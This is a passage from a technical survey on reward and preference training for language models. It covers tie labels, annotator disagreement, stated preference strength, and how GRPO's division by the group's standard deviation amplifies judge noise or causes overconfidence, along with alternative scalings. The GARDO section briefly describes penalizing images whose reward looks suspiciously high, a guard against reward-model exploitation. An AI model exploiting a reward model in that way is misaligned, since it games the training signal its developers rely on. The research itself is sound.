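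In all these experiments, Moya and colleagues knew which features were irrelevant and could change them without affecting quality. They have not yet tested the selection methods on natural preference data. An earlier method, *RRM* (2024), doesn't require knowing which features are irrelevant, because it takes two answers written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. But those answers may also differ in relevant ways, and the theory of tie training doesn't cover that case.

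### When an even split hides a disagreement

An even vote may mean that the judges don't care which output wins, or that two groups of them care strongly and disagree. The 11–11 vote on the summaries about childhood places could be either. A tie label is right in the first case. But if half the judges want a short answer and half want a detailed one, a tie label would teach the model that length is irrelevant, even though it matters to every judge. A better policy might be to ask the user or adapt to the request.

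In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that keep each annotator's verdict: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred opposite answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

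Most of these disagreements came from taste or unclear requests. In a hand-checked sample, differences over how much detail to give contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

Ordinary reward models still clearly favored one answer when annotators were divided or mostly saw a tie. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favored answer an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66% when most of them called a tie. On HelpSteer2, the ratings predicted by another model differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they were divided and 0.86 when most saw a tie. Training on every individual label reduced the gap for ties to 0.34, but it also reduced the gap for agreed preferences to 0.68. Zhang and colleagues instead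 trained reward models to predict a distribution of ratings, which made the models better at detecting pairs that divided annotators.

Which response wins sometimes depends on the kind of annotator a developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the labels that two experts and two crowdworkers gave each pair in MultiPref. The two experts gave different labels from each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Pooling the four votes on one of these reversed pairs gives a 2–2 split, which looks like indifference. However, with only two people in each group, some of the reversals must be due to chance.

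Expert and crowd labels still ranked the dataset's six models in the same order, because most differences between the labels averaged out. Training on individual pairs offers less protection from those differences. Language models used as judges may also match one group more closely than the other. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

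A single numerical score can hide the same conflict. A trip that every traveler finds acceptable and one that half love and half hate may get nearly equal scores. Which one scores higher then depends on how the judge weighs the travelers, and Zheng and colleagues found that rewording a plan changed these weights. They propose scoring the plan separately for each traveler and combining the scores with weights fixed in advance.

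### Mild and strong preferences count alike

Even when everyone agrees, a record of which response won omits how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best model from such records. Suppose model 1 corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model 2 improves the wording on another. A developer who cares most about medicine and one who cares most about wording would record the same winner on each prompt but want different models. Because their records are identical, any algorithm must return the same model to both developers, and one of them will get the wrong model.

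More votes would not separate important differences from trivial ones. Nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, and nearly everyone prefers a correctly spelled answer to the same answer with a typo. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a large gap because it measures how much people agree, and they can agree about a trivial difference. Strength labels have the same limitation when they stand for the share of people who prefer an answer.

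Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, and trained with the loss

L = (d − w)²,

where d is the DPO margin and w is the adjusted amount. This resembles IPO with a different target for each pair. In one example, an answer about data structures replaced a meaningless error message, and w was 6.34. In another, w was only 0.13, because both answers explained "nuclear family" adequately. The loss therefore asks for almost no margin on a near-tie.

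The usual objection is that people state such amounts unreliably. One test had labelers judge answers to three prompts and then say which of two models they preferred overall. Across 401 trials, training on the amounts favored the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, training on the amounts favored the preferred model 92% of the time, and DPO did so 33% of the time. This suggests that a person's stated amounts contain useful information despite the noise. The test is weaker evidence that amounts are comparable between people, and the labelers did not actually pay the amounts they stated.

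With simulated preferences, for which a reward model supplied exact strengths, the new loss achieved 50% higher average reward than DPO. The gains were smaller with amounts stated by people. On new pairs, the policy trained on these amounts favored the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the DPO policy. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the pairs by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, 66.7% to 55.6%, as a developer should expect, because the new loss gives less weight to small improvements.

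## Dividing by the group's standard deviation: what it distorts and when it helps

A judge can record how much better one output is than another, as the people in Whitfill and Slocum's study did, but GRPO can discard that information when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Critics have shown that this division changes what a policy learns, and defenders have shown that it can speed up training. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from tasks with right-or-wrong answers, and graded scores make the drawbacks worse.

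### Equal weight for unequal groups

Let s_i stand for ∇ log π(y_i|x), the direction in parameter space that makes output y_i more probable. Without scaling, a group of G outputs contributes

g = (1/G) × Σ (r_i − mean(r)) × s_i

to the update. Leaving ε aside, group scaling multiplies this whole contribution by 1/std(r). The contribution keeps its direction, and only its length changes. In the earlier example of two groups with identical advantages, the multiplier is 89 for the near-tied group (rewards from 7.00 to 7.03) and 0.45 for the widely spread one (rewards from 2 to 8).

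Before the division, a group's squared advantages add up to G times the variance of its rewards, which is 0.0005 for the near-tied group and 20 for the other. After the division, they add up to G for every group whose rewards differ at all, so both groups have a total of 4. Li and colleagues prove the same property in their study of recommendation models, but their total is G − 1 because they divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation. If the directions s_i are unrelated to one another and equally long, the typical length of a group's contribution depends only on this total, so both groups typically move the policy equally far.

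With a noisy judge, the shift increases the share of the training signal that is noise. Suppose the judge from before, whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, scores large groups of outputs for two prompts. True quality has a standard deviation of 0.02 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. Without scaling, the near-tied prompt supplies 4% of the total squared advantage. With group scaling, it supplies half, and 99% of that half is noise. Across both prompts, scaling raises the share of noise from 7% to 51%.

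### Very easy and very hard questions

The best-known objection concerns right-or-wrong rewards, where judge noise is usually small. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "question-level difficulty bias". If a share m of the answers in a group is right, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(m(1 − m)), which is 0.5 for an even split and shrinks as the answers become mostly right or mostly wrong. Dividing by it therefore gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Reinforcement learning developers more often normalize advantages across a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weight of the questions.

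The proposed alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by the standard deviation. It also drops the division by answer length, which had reduced the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. When Liu, Chen and colleagues tested both methods on math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. Because they removed both divisions at once, the test does not isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and the change in length most likely came from removing the division by length.

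Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how large the boost is. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − m)/std(r), and a wrong one has −m/std(r). Averaging over the group gives a contribution of

std(r) × (average s of right answers − average s of wrong answers).

Without the division, the first factor is the variance instead of the standard deviation. In groups of eight, the factors are:

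| Right answers out of 8 | Multiplier, 1/std(r) | Factor without division | Factor with group scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 or 5 | 2.07 | 0.234 | 0.484 |
| 2 or 6 | 2.31 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
| 1 or 7 | 3.02 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 0 or 8 | – | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more relative weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, but evenly split groups still get the most. A group with a single right answer gets 44% as much weight as an evenly split group without the division, and 66% as much with it.

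### What the scaled update maximizes

The reweighting amounts to a change of objective. Let p be the chance that the policy answers a question correctly. With large groups, the unscaled update is on average proportional to ∇p, so training raises the success rate itself. Group scaling divides this by the standard deviation:

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin(√p)].

The equality holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Training therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the questions instead of the average of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) reports this objective for GRPO. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) finds the same transform for a related reward, the chance of at least one right answer in K tries. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives a short proof for GRPO with large groups.

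The derivative of the objective is the weight a small improvement receives. It is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Raising the success rate on one question from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to the objective, while raising it from 89% to 99% adds 0.48.

Statisticians have long used this transform on proportions because it makes them about equally noisy at every value. An estimate of p from G answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/G), which is smallest near 0 and 1. After the transform, the standard deviation is about 1/√G everywhere. Group scaling in effect measures progress on each question in units of that question's sampling noise. The transform always increases with p, so a policy that answers everything correctly maximizes both objectives, though training may take a different path to it. If a model cannot answer everything correctly, training may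 also produce a different trade-off between questions.

The weight of 10 applies to very large groups. A group of eight that contains both right and wrong answers has at least one of each, so the multiplier never exceeds 3.02. At a success rate of 99%, about 92% of groups of eight contain only right answers and contribute nothing to the update. Averaged over all groups of eight, the division multiplies the expected update by about 3.0 at a 99% success rate and 2.1 at 50%. Larger groups allow stronger reweighting. With the 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier can range from 2 to 8.1.

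Bay and Yearick measured this effect on a real mix of questions, using the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. By their calculation, group scaling raises extreme problems' share of the objective's gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved the success rate on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. A developer who wants the model to solve new problems may want the extra weight.

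Right answers to hard questions get too little credit compared with what the policy's true success rate would give them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers only groups with both right and wrong answers, since the others produce no update. Suppose the policy solves a question 5% of the time and one answer in a group of eight is right. The group's mean is 0.125 instead of the true 0.05, so the right answer gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 0.95. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct this, because it comes from the same unrepresentative group. The scaled advantage is 2.65, while the true mean and standard deviation would give 4.36. This finding is compatible with the objection that group scaling gives hard questions too much weight, because that objection uses a different baseline, an objective that counts every gain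 in success rate equally.

### Graded scores have no such limit

Graded rewards can differ by much less than a whole right answer, and the divisor shrinks with them. Li and colleagues prove that for rewards of 0 or 1 in groups of eight, the multipliers of any two mixed groups differ by a factor of at most 1.51. The same calculation can be applied to other scales:

| Possible rewards, groups of eight | Smallest nonzero standard deviation | Largest | Ratio |
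|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.331 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 to 10, whole numbers | 0.331 | 4.5 | 14 |
| Average of 40 yes-or-no votes | 0.0083 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 1 to 10, steps of 0.1 | 0.033 | 4.5 | 136 |
| 1 to 10, steps of 0.01 | 0.0033 | 4.5 | 1,361 |

The row with 40 votes resembles a reward that Li and colleagues considered for recommendations, the share of human responders who named a title. Suppose one of eight lists includes a title that one responder out of 40 named, and the other lists score nothing. The rewards are then 0.025 and seven zeros. Li and colleagues' formula gives advantages of 2.47 and −0.35, the same as if all 40 people had named the title. When the differences in a group are about as large as the error from having so few responders, the advantages are still full-sized, but their signs depend on who happened to reply.

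In one run, training a 3-billion-parameter model on averaged rewards with group scaling failed, and the model's KL divergence from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But that run did not control the length of the lists. With length control, the 2-billion-parameter model trained without trouble and did about as well as with 0-or-1 rewards. Its recall was 0.58 points higher with group scaling than with batch scaling. Li and colleagues therefore describe the n-fold amplification as a worst case.

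The structure of their data helps explain why the division did so little harm. At each position in the lists, the averaged reward usually differed from the 0-or-1 reward only by a constant factor, because a matching title had typically come from one responder. At the start of training, the two differed in more than scale at only 5.8% of positions. For most groups, the division therefore turned a small but meaningful difference back into a hit or miss. There is no comparable reason to enlarge the difference when a judge scores one essay 7.01 and another 7.00.

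Without the division, groups with little spread fade out of the update on their own. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, state this as a limit on the length of a group's contribution:

‖g‖ ≤ std(r) × C,

where C depends on the lengths of the directions s_i. The limit follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and applies to advantages that subtract the mean but do not divide. If the standard deviation falls to a hundredth, so does the greatest possible contribution. Dividing by std(r) cancels the first factor and leaves ‖g‖ ≤ C, so the limit no longer depends on the spread, and a near-tied group can push as hard as any other.

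Wang, Gui and colleagues studied language models that act over several turns, in tasks such as planning puzzles and web navigation. They sorted prompts into six equal-sized sets by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with reward variance. Where the variance was near zero, a substantial gradient remained but carried almost no useful signal. The gradient from the KL penalty and a term that encourages varied outputs was about the same in every set. They argue that when reward differences are small, these general terms dominate, and the model drifts toward stock reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the prompt.

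Near-ties can thus do harm with or without the division. If the rewards aren't divided, the general terms can outweigh a weak reward signal. Dividing keeps the reward term at full strength, but in a near-tied group most of that strength comes from the judge's errors.

### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

Group scaling never changes the sign of an advantage within a group, but it can change the sign of the average over many groups, and then training moves steadily in the wrong direction. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this when they trained models to state the probability of an event. If a model stated probability q, its reward was log q if the event occurred and log(1 − q) if it did not. The expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability p.

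Their first experiment was a simulation with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A minimal model chose one of 99 answers, from 0.01 to 0.99. Trained with GRPO, the model learned to answer 0.99 for every category whose true probability was above one half and 0.01 for every category below. When GRPO was run without dividing by the standard deviation, the model's answers closely matched the true probabilities.

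The second experiment used real laboratory data. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, had to estimate how likely it was that reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in human cells. The model gave a percentage from 1 to 99, training used groups of four answers, and the test used genes whose effects the model had not seen. Bereket and Leskovec also tried PPO and RLOO, a method that subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide. Calibration error, in the table below, is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies:

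| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with group scaling | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

The methods were nearly equal in accuracy, which here means only whether the model put the probability on the correct side of 50%. Group scaling was slightly worse at ranking likely effects above unlikely ones, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.72 for the others (guessing would score 0.5).

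The two versions of GRPO differ only in the division, so this experiment isolates its effect, unlike the test of Dr. GRPO. Changing how tightly the algorithm limited each update made almost no difference in the simulation. The gene experiment may overstate the size of the error. The reward on validation data began to fall early in the GRPO run, but the researchers evaluated a late version of the model to match the other methods. An earlier version might have been less overconfident.

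A group of two answers shows how the error arises. Suppose the event has a true probability of 70%, and the model answers 0.7 once and 0.9 once. Both answers face the same outcome:

| Outcome | Reward for 0.9 minus reward for 0.7 | Advantage of 0.9 with group scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | +0.25 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −1.10 | −1 |
| Average | −0.15 | +0.4 |

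The raw rewards favor the correct probability because they penalize overconfidence heavily when it is wrong. Group scaling makes that large loss count no more than the small gain, so only how often each answer gets the better reward matters, and the higher probability does so 70% of the time. The same reasoning favors 0.99 over 0.9, so the stated probability keeps rising.

For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximate formula for the average advantage of an answer q:

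p × (log q − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (log(1 − q) − μ₀)/σ₀.

μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and typical standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same when it does not. When the answers spread evenly over all probabilities, the two standard deviations are similar and the distortion is small. As the answers concentrate above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, because log(1 − q) changes faster than log q there. Dividing by σ₀ then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence, so the answers move higher and the imbalance grows. The researchers calculated the same bias for another common reward, the negative squared error of the probability, but did not train a model with it.

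### Judges that learn from uncertain preferences

Bereket and Leskovec list preference modeling among the tasks that require reasoning about uncertain outcomes. They did not test it, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge trained to estimate the probability that people will prefer one output to another. Suppose 55% of people prefer output A to output B, and each training example uses one person's label. In a group of two estimates of the probability that people prefer A, the higher one gets an advantage of +1 55% of the time and −1 45% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.1. This pushes the judge toward certainty, though more weakly than a pair on which people nearly all agree. After enough training, the judge could report 99% for both pairs.

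The usual test of a judge would miss this overconfidence, because the judge still picks the more popular output. To detect it, a developer has to compare the judge's stated probabilities with the votes of several people on new pairs. If the probabilities later serve as rewards for a policy, the two outputs in a near-tie receive rewards of 0.99 and 0.01, and rescaling the rewards at that stage cannot restore the original difference.

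The problem affects judges that report a probability and earn a graded reward for it. A judge that only names the winner, earning 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, does best by always naming the more popular output, with or without the division, so its certainty comes from the reward itself. Rank-GRPO, the existing method that Li and colleagues compared with their own, also scores each group against one randomly chosen responder, but its rewards are 0 or 1, so in groups of eight that contain both rewards, the divisor can distort the average by at most a factor of 1.51.

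### The case for dividing

The best theoretical defense of group scaling treats it as a way to choose step sizes. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, start from the standard rule that a long optimization step is safe where the objective is nearly straight but can overshoot where it curves sharply. They prove that the curvature of a question's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p), the variance of its rewards. Questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right therefore allow longer steps, and dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the steps on those questions.

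They then compare guarantees on how quickly the gradient for each question must become small, which is a sign that training is approaching a point where it can improve no further. After T steps, the guarantee for group scaling equals the one for unscaled training multiplied by

C = 2.5 × the average of √(p(1 − p)) over training.

A smaller C means a faster guaranteed rate. Group scaling has the better guarantee when the average standard deviation, over questions and steps, is below 0.4. A question's standard deviation is 0.4 when its success rate is 20% or 80%. If the policy answered every question correctly half the time throughout training, C would be 1.25, and the guarantee would be worse than without group scaling. These are worst-case guarantees, so the two methods may not rank the same way in actual runs.

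The proof assumes that each question has one right answer and that rewards are 0 or 1. It uses exact gradients and true standard deviations instead of estimates from a few samples. It also assumes a simplified policy in which training on one question does not affect the others. Ge and colleagues tested this last assumption on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that gradients from different questions were nearly unrelated at first but became more closely linked during training.

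In the main experiments with this model, all methods subtracted the group's mean and differed only in the divisor. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on easy and hard school math problems from a set called GSM8K and on level 2 of a harder set called MATH:

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
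| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

All methods used the learning rate that was best for training without a divisor, so poor tuning of that version doesn't explain its lower scores. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps and separated over the next 200, as success rates on different questions spread apart. C was already below 1 during those first 100 steps, so a low C alone is not enough to produce a visible gain. The questions that still produce updates must also differ in difficulty, or their divisors will all be about the same.

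Results with a 7-billion-parameter model depended on the training questions. On a set where the model could already solve 68% of the problems, group scaling reached 85.9% accuracy on the training questions late in the run, compared with 86.1% for no scaling and 85.4% for batch scaling. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. After training on a harder set, group scaling led batch scaling by about 2 points and no scaling by about 6 on AMC, a set of competition problems, though that comparison used one run per method and a small test. Model size alone therefore does not explain why the gain disappeared when the model could already solve most of the training questions.

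Ge and colleagues give two more reasons why the effect can be small in practice. In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of 1.5. The AdamW optimizer, which most developers use, also largely cancels any factor that multiplies all gradients equally, so only the differences between groups matter.

They also propose IS-GRPO, which avoids the change of objective. It samples questions in proportion to their estimated standard deviation, then divides by the group's standard deviation as usual. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update follows the average success rate instead of the arcsine transform. On the largely solved training set, IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, partly because it stopped drawing samples for solved questions. With a graded judge, the same rule would rarely pick prompts whose outputs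 are nearly tied, but the tests covered only right-or-wrong rewards.

### What a small spread means

The defense of this division holds when a small spread reflects the question's actual difficulty. If a reliable checker marks one answer in eight as right, the policy rarely succeeds on that question, and the one success warrants a large update. The critics are still right that the division makes the policy maximize something other than its average success rate. A developer can accept this in exchange for faster learning or more progress on hard questions. The tradeoff is most attractive when questions vary in difficulty, many remain unsolved, and training on one interferes little with the others.

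Graded scores can meet the same condition if each prompt has its own scale and the differences on it are real, as with most of the averaged rewards for recommendations. The condition fails when the spread comes mainly from noise in the judge's scores. If quality within a group has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noise is 0.2, the divisor is about 0.2, and it would stay there even if the outputs were equally good. It then measures the judge's inconsistency instead of the curvature of the objective, and the convergence proof, which requires exact gradients and true spreads, no longer justifies dividing by it. Scoring the same outputs repeatedly shows how much of a group's spread is noise. When the spread of single scores is 1.4 times the noise, half of the group's squared advantage reflects quality, and at lower ratios most of it is noise.

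A precise reward is not sufficient either. In the gene experiment, the program computed every reward exactly. The problem arose because a single chance outcome determined the rewards for the whole group, and large and small losses were then divided by different amounts. The proof of faster convergence does not cover this case, because it assumes that the same answer to a question always earns the same reward.

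With right-or-wrong rewards, a question that the policy has mastered drops out of the update because all its answers score 1. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would be unanimous and contribute nothing. With graded scores, the answers to a mastered question rarely tie exactly. A judge might score eight good answers between 9.0 and 9.2, and group scaling would give those differences as much total weight as the differences on a question where half the answers fail. As the policy improves and more of its answers become equally good, a growing share of the update can come from score differences that the judge would not repeat if it scored the answers again.

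## Choosing another scale: none, batch-wide, floored or filtered

Group scaling makes the size of a group's update depend on that group's own spread. To avoid this, a developer can drop the divisor, compute it over the whole batch, stop it from falling below a chosen value, shrink advantages according to the noise, or skip groups with too little spread.

The table shows the advantage each option gives the highest-scoring output in each of two groups. The scores come from the judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The near-tied outputs score 6.85, 6.95, 7.05 and 7.15. Noise alone would usually spread four equally good outputs more widely than that. The clearly different outputs score 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the formulas, d is an output's reward minus its group's mean, s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and S is the standard deviation of d over the batch, which here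 contains only these two groups. ρ is the estimated share of a group's variance that comes from quality.

| Option | Advantage | Near-tie | Clear difference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group scaling | d / s | 1.34 | 1.34 | Noise gets full-sized updates |
| No division | d | 0.15 | 3.00 | Wide score ranges dominate |
| Batch scaling | d / S | 0.09 | 1.89 | Depends on the rest of the batch |
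| Batch scaling, then squaring | sign(d) × (d/S)² | 0.009 | 3.59 | Enlarges large errors too |
| Floor of 1 | d / max(s, 1) | 0.15 | 1.34 | The right floor differs by judge |
| Reliability weighting | ρ × d / s | 0 | 1.33 | Needs a good estimate of the noise |
| Filtering | d / s, or 0 if s is small | 0 | 1.34 | Discards small real differences |

None of these options turns a wrong sign into a right one. They only limit how far an error can push the policy.

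### Leaving out the division

The best evidence for dropping the divisor with a learned judge comes from Li and colleagues at Meta, whose 2025 method DARLING rewards outputs for being good and different from one another. They argue that dividing helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together.

They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored eight outputs per prompt. One version of the training used the quality score alone. Another multiplied it by the share of an output's four-word sequences that appeared in no other output of the group. DARLING multiplied it by the share of the group's other outputs that differed in meaning, according to a trained classifier. GPT-4o judged the two quality benchmarks, and a separate benchmark counted how many distinct answers the model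 gave when asked the same question repeatedly. Each cell shows the result with group scaling, then without it:

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

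Removing the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.5 to 5.3 points. This is more convincing than a rise in the training reward because the evaluation used a different judge. DARLING's small drop on creative writing is well within the benchmark's margin of error of about three points. But each row compares only two trained models, so chance differences between runs could account for part of the gains.

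The effect of removing the division on diversity depended on the reward. Before training, the model gave 5.28 distinct answers. Training on quality alone cut this to 2.08, and removing the division recovered very little of the loss. With DARLING's reward, removing the division raised the number from 3.35 to slightly above its level before training. One possible reason is that when all eight answers differ in meaning, their diversity scores are equal and only the quality scores separate them. Group scaling then enlarges even tiny quality differences and pushes the policy toward one of the answers. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference.

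*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies other rewards that depend on the rest of the group. For one diversity bonus, the division shifted the probability at which training settles on an answer by up to 0.19, and this shift rose and fell irregularly with group size. Policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predicted values. The paper omits the division from all its main methods.

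*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes the same choice for graded rewards. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter policy, removing the division made the reward rise faster and reach a higher peak. This was the same reward used in training, so we can't tell from the test whether the outputs also improved.

### Image generators without the division

Reward models for images often give similar scores to similar pictures, so He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, expected group scaling to magnify meaningless differences. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with 24 images per prompt. One training reward measured how accurately the image showed a requested piece of text. The other columns are measures that training did not use, including HPSv3, a model of human preferences:

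| Model | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Group scaling | 0.93 | 4.67 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| No division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| No division, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 5.07 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

Removing the division barely reduced text accuracy. It recovered about half of the lost aesthetic score and a third of the lost diversity, but only 13% of the loss on HPSv3. Results were similar when the reward checked whether images contained the right objects, colors and positions. In that case, HPSv3 fell to 6.73 with the division and 6.91 without it.

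He and colleagues therefore consider the change useful but insufficient. A KL penalty protected the other measures much better but reduced text accuracy. GARDO applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with the scores of two other reward models. It also updates the reference model during training and gives good images more weight if they differ from the rest of their group. Both training rewards in these experiments were rule-based checks, so the results only indirectly support the explanation about near-identical reward-model scores.

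### What the divisor was doing

Without a divisor, judges with different scales no longer count equally. Suppose a program scores code as 0 or 1 and a language model scores essays from 1 to 10, with typical standard deviations of 0.5 and 2 within a group. An essay group then has 16 times the total squared advantage of a code group of the same size. The developer can prevent this by dividing each judge's scores by its own fixed constant.

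The division also affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. If groups typically have a standard deviation of 0.25, dividing by it makes the reward term about four times as strong, so removing the division shifts the balance as much as multiplying β by four. The AdamW optimizer largely cancels a factor common to all gradients, but this factor scales only the reward term, so AdamW cannot restore the balance. A developer who drops the division should therefore retune both the learning rate and β. Li and colleagues list one learning rate and one β, 0.001, for their chatbot experiments, so a change in this balance may explain part of the improvement.

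### One divisor for the whole batch

Batch scaling keeps updates at a steady overall size when the judge's scale changes, and it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps in different groups. Researchers use the name for two different calculations, though. One subtracts each group's own mean and then divides by a standard deviation computed over the batch. The other also subtracts the batch's mean instead of the group's:

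(r − batch mean) / batch standard deviation.

For the two groups in the first table, the batch mean is 6 and the standard deviation of the raw scores is 1.87. All four near-tied outputs then get positive advantages, from 0.45 to 0.61, because their prompt was easier. The output that scored 6 on the other prompt gets zero, although it was above its group's average.

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that, when training a model to expand search queries and documents, advantages normalized over the batch mostly reflected how difficult each query was, and the model learned almost nothing. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by any standard deviation worked best, ahead of dividing by the group's standard deviation.

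Even when each group's own mean is subtracted, dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes an output's advantage depend on what else is in the batch. Suppose a batch has 48 groups scored from 1 to 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the judge instead gives half the outputs in one group a 1 and the other half a 10, the batch's standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 0.70, and the advantages in the other 47 groups shrink to 36% of their former size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that statistics from small minibatches, the portions of a batch used for single updates, can also be noisy. Computing the divisor before splitting the batch reduces this noise.

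Batch scaling also stops protecting against near-ties when they fill the batch. If every group has scores like 6.85, 6.95, 7.05 and 7.15, then S equals s, and the top output again gets an advantage of 1.34. This can happen late in training, when most outputs are good. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on mathematics. On easy problems, the rewards soon became almost uniform, and removing the standard deviation from batch-level normalization then made training more stable and effective. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied, and removing it made little difference.

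In another experiment, Liu and colleagues subtracted the group's mean in every run, then divided by either the group's or the batch's standard deviation. Dividing by the batch's gave better accuracy. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevented excessive updates. If that is the whole explanation, a lower learning rate might also have helped group scaling.

### Making small differences smaller still

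Dropping the division makes an advantage proportional to the difference in reward. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, argue that this still gives noise too much influence, and propose

A = sign(d) × |d|^(1+γ),

with batch scaling in place of group scaling. A positive γ shrinks small deviations relative to large ones. Their example has two groups of images scored for how well they match a prompt, one with scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 and the other with 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. Without group scaling, the first group's advantages are ten times as large as the second's, and with γ = 1 they are 100 times as large.

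The formula comes from changing how the method measures the size of a policy update. The usual measure adds up (change in probability)² / π over the outputs, where π is each output's current probability. Sun and colleagues divide each output's term by |A|^γ, so the probabilities of outputs with large advantages can change more for the same measured size. Solving for the best update under this measure multiplies each advantage by |A|^γ.

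They compared the method with DanceGRPO, which applies GRPO with group scaling to image generators. Both used a mixture of two reward models, and two other benchmarks tested how well images followed instructions:

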